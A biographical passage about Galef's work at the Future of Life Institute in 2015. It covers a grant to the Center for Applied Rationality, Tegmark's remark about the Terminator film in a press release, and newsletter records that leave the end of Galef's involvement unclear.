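A smaller grant of $111,757 funded Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers. Galef's sister was the centre's president at the time. Expert reviewers assessed the applications, and Galef's documented role in the programme was publicity. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* (2015) later gave the total for the round as $6.5 million.

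A new *Terminator* film was opening the week of the announcement, and Tegmark used the announcement to say that the danger of its story was "that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The January posts had lacked this kind of correction. Galef may have contributed to the press release, but it has no named author.

The press release is also the last dated record of Galef at the institute. The next newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), came out on 16 August under the name "admin", which anyone with access to the website could have used. By the end of December, Conn was signing the newsletter. Galef may have left in the second half of 2015, or he may have stayed on without signing anything. It is unclear whether he was still volunteering in 2016 or what jobs he held later.
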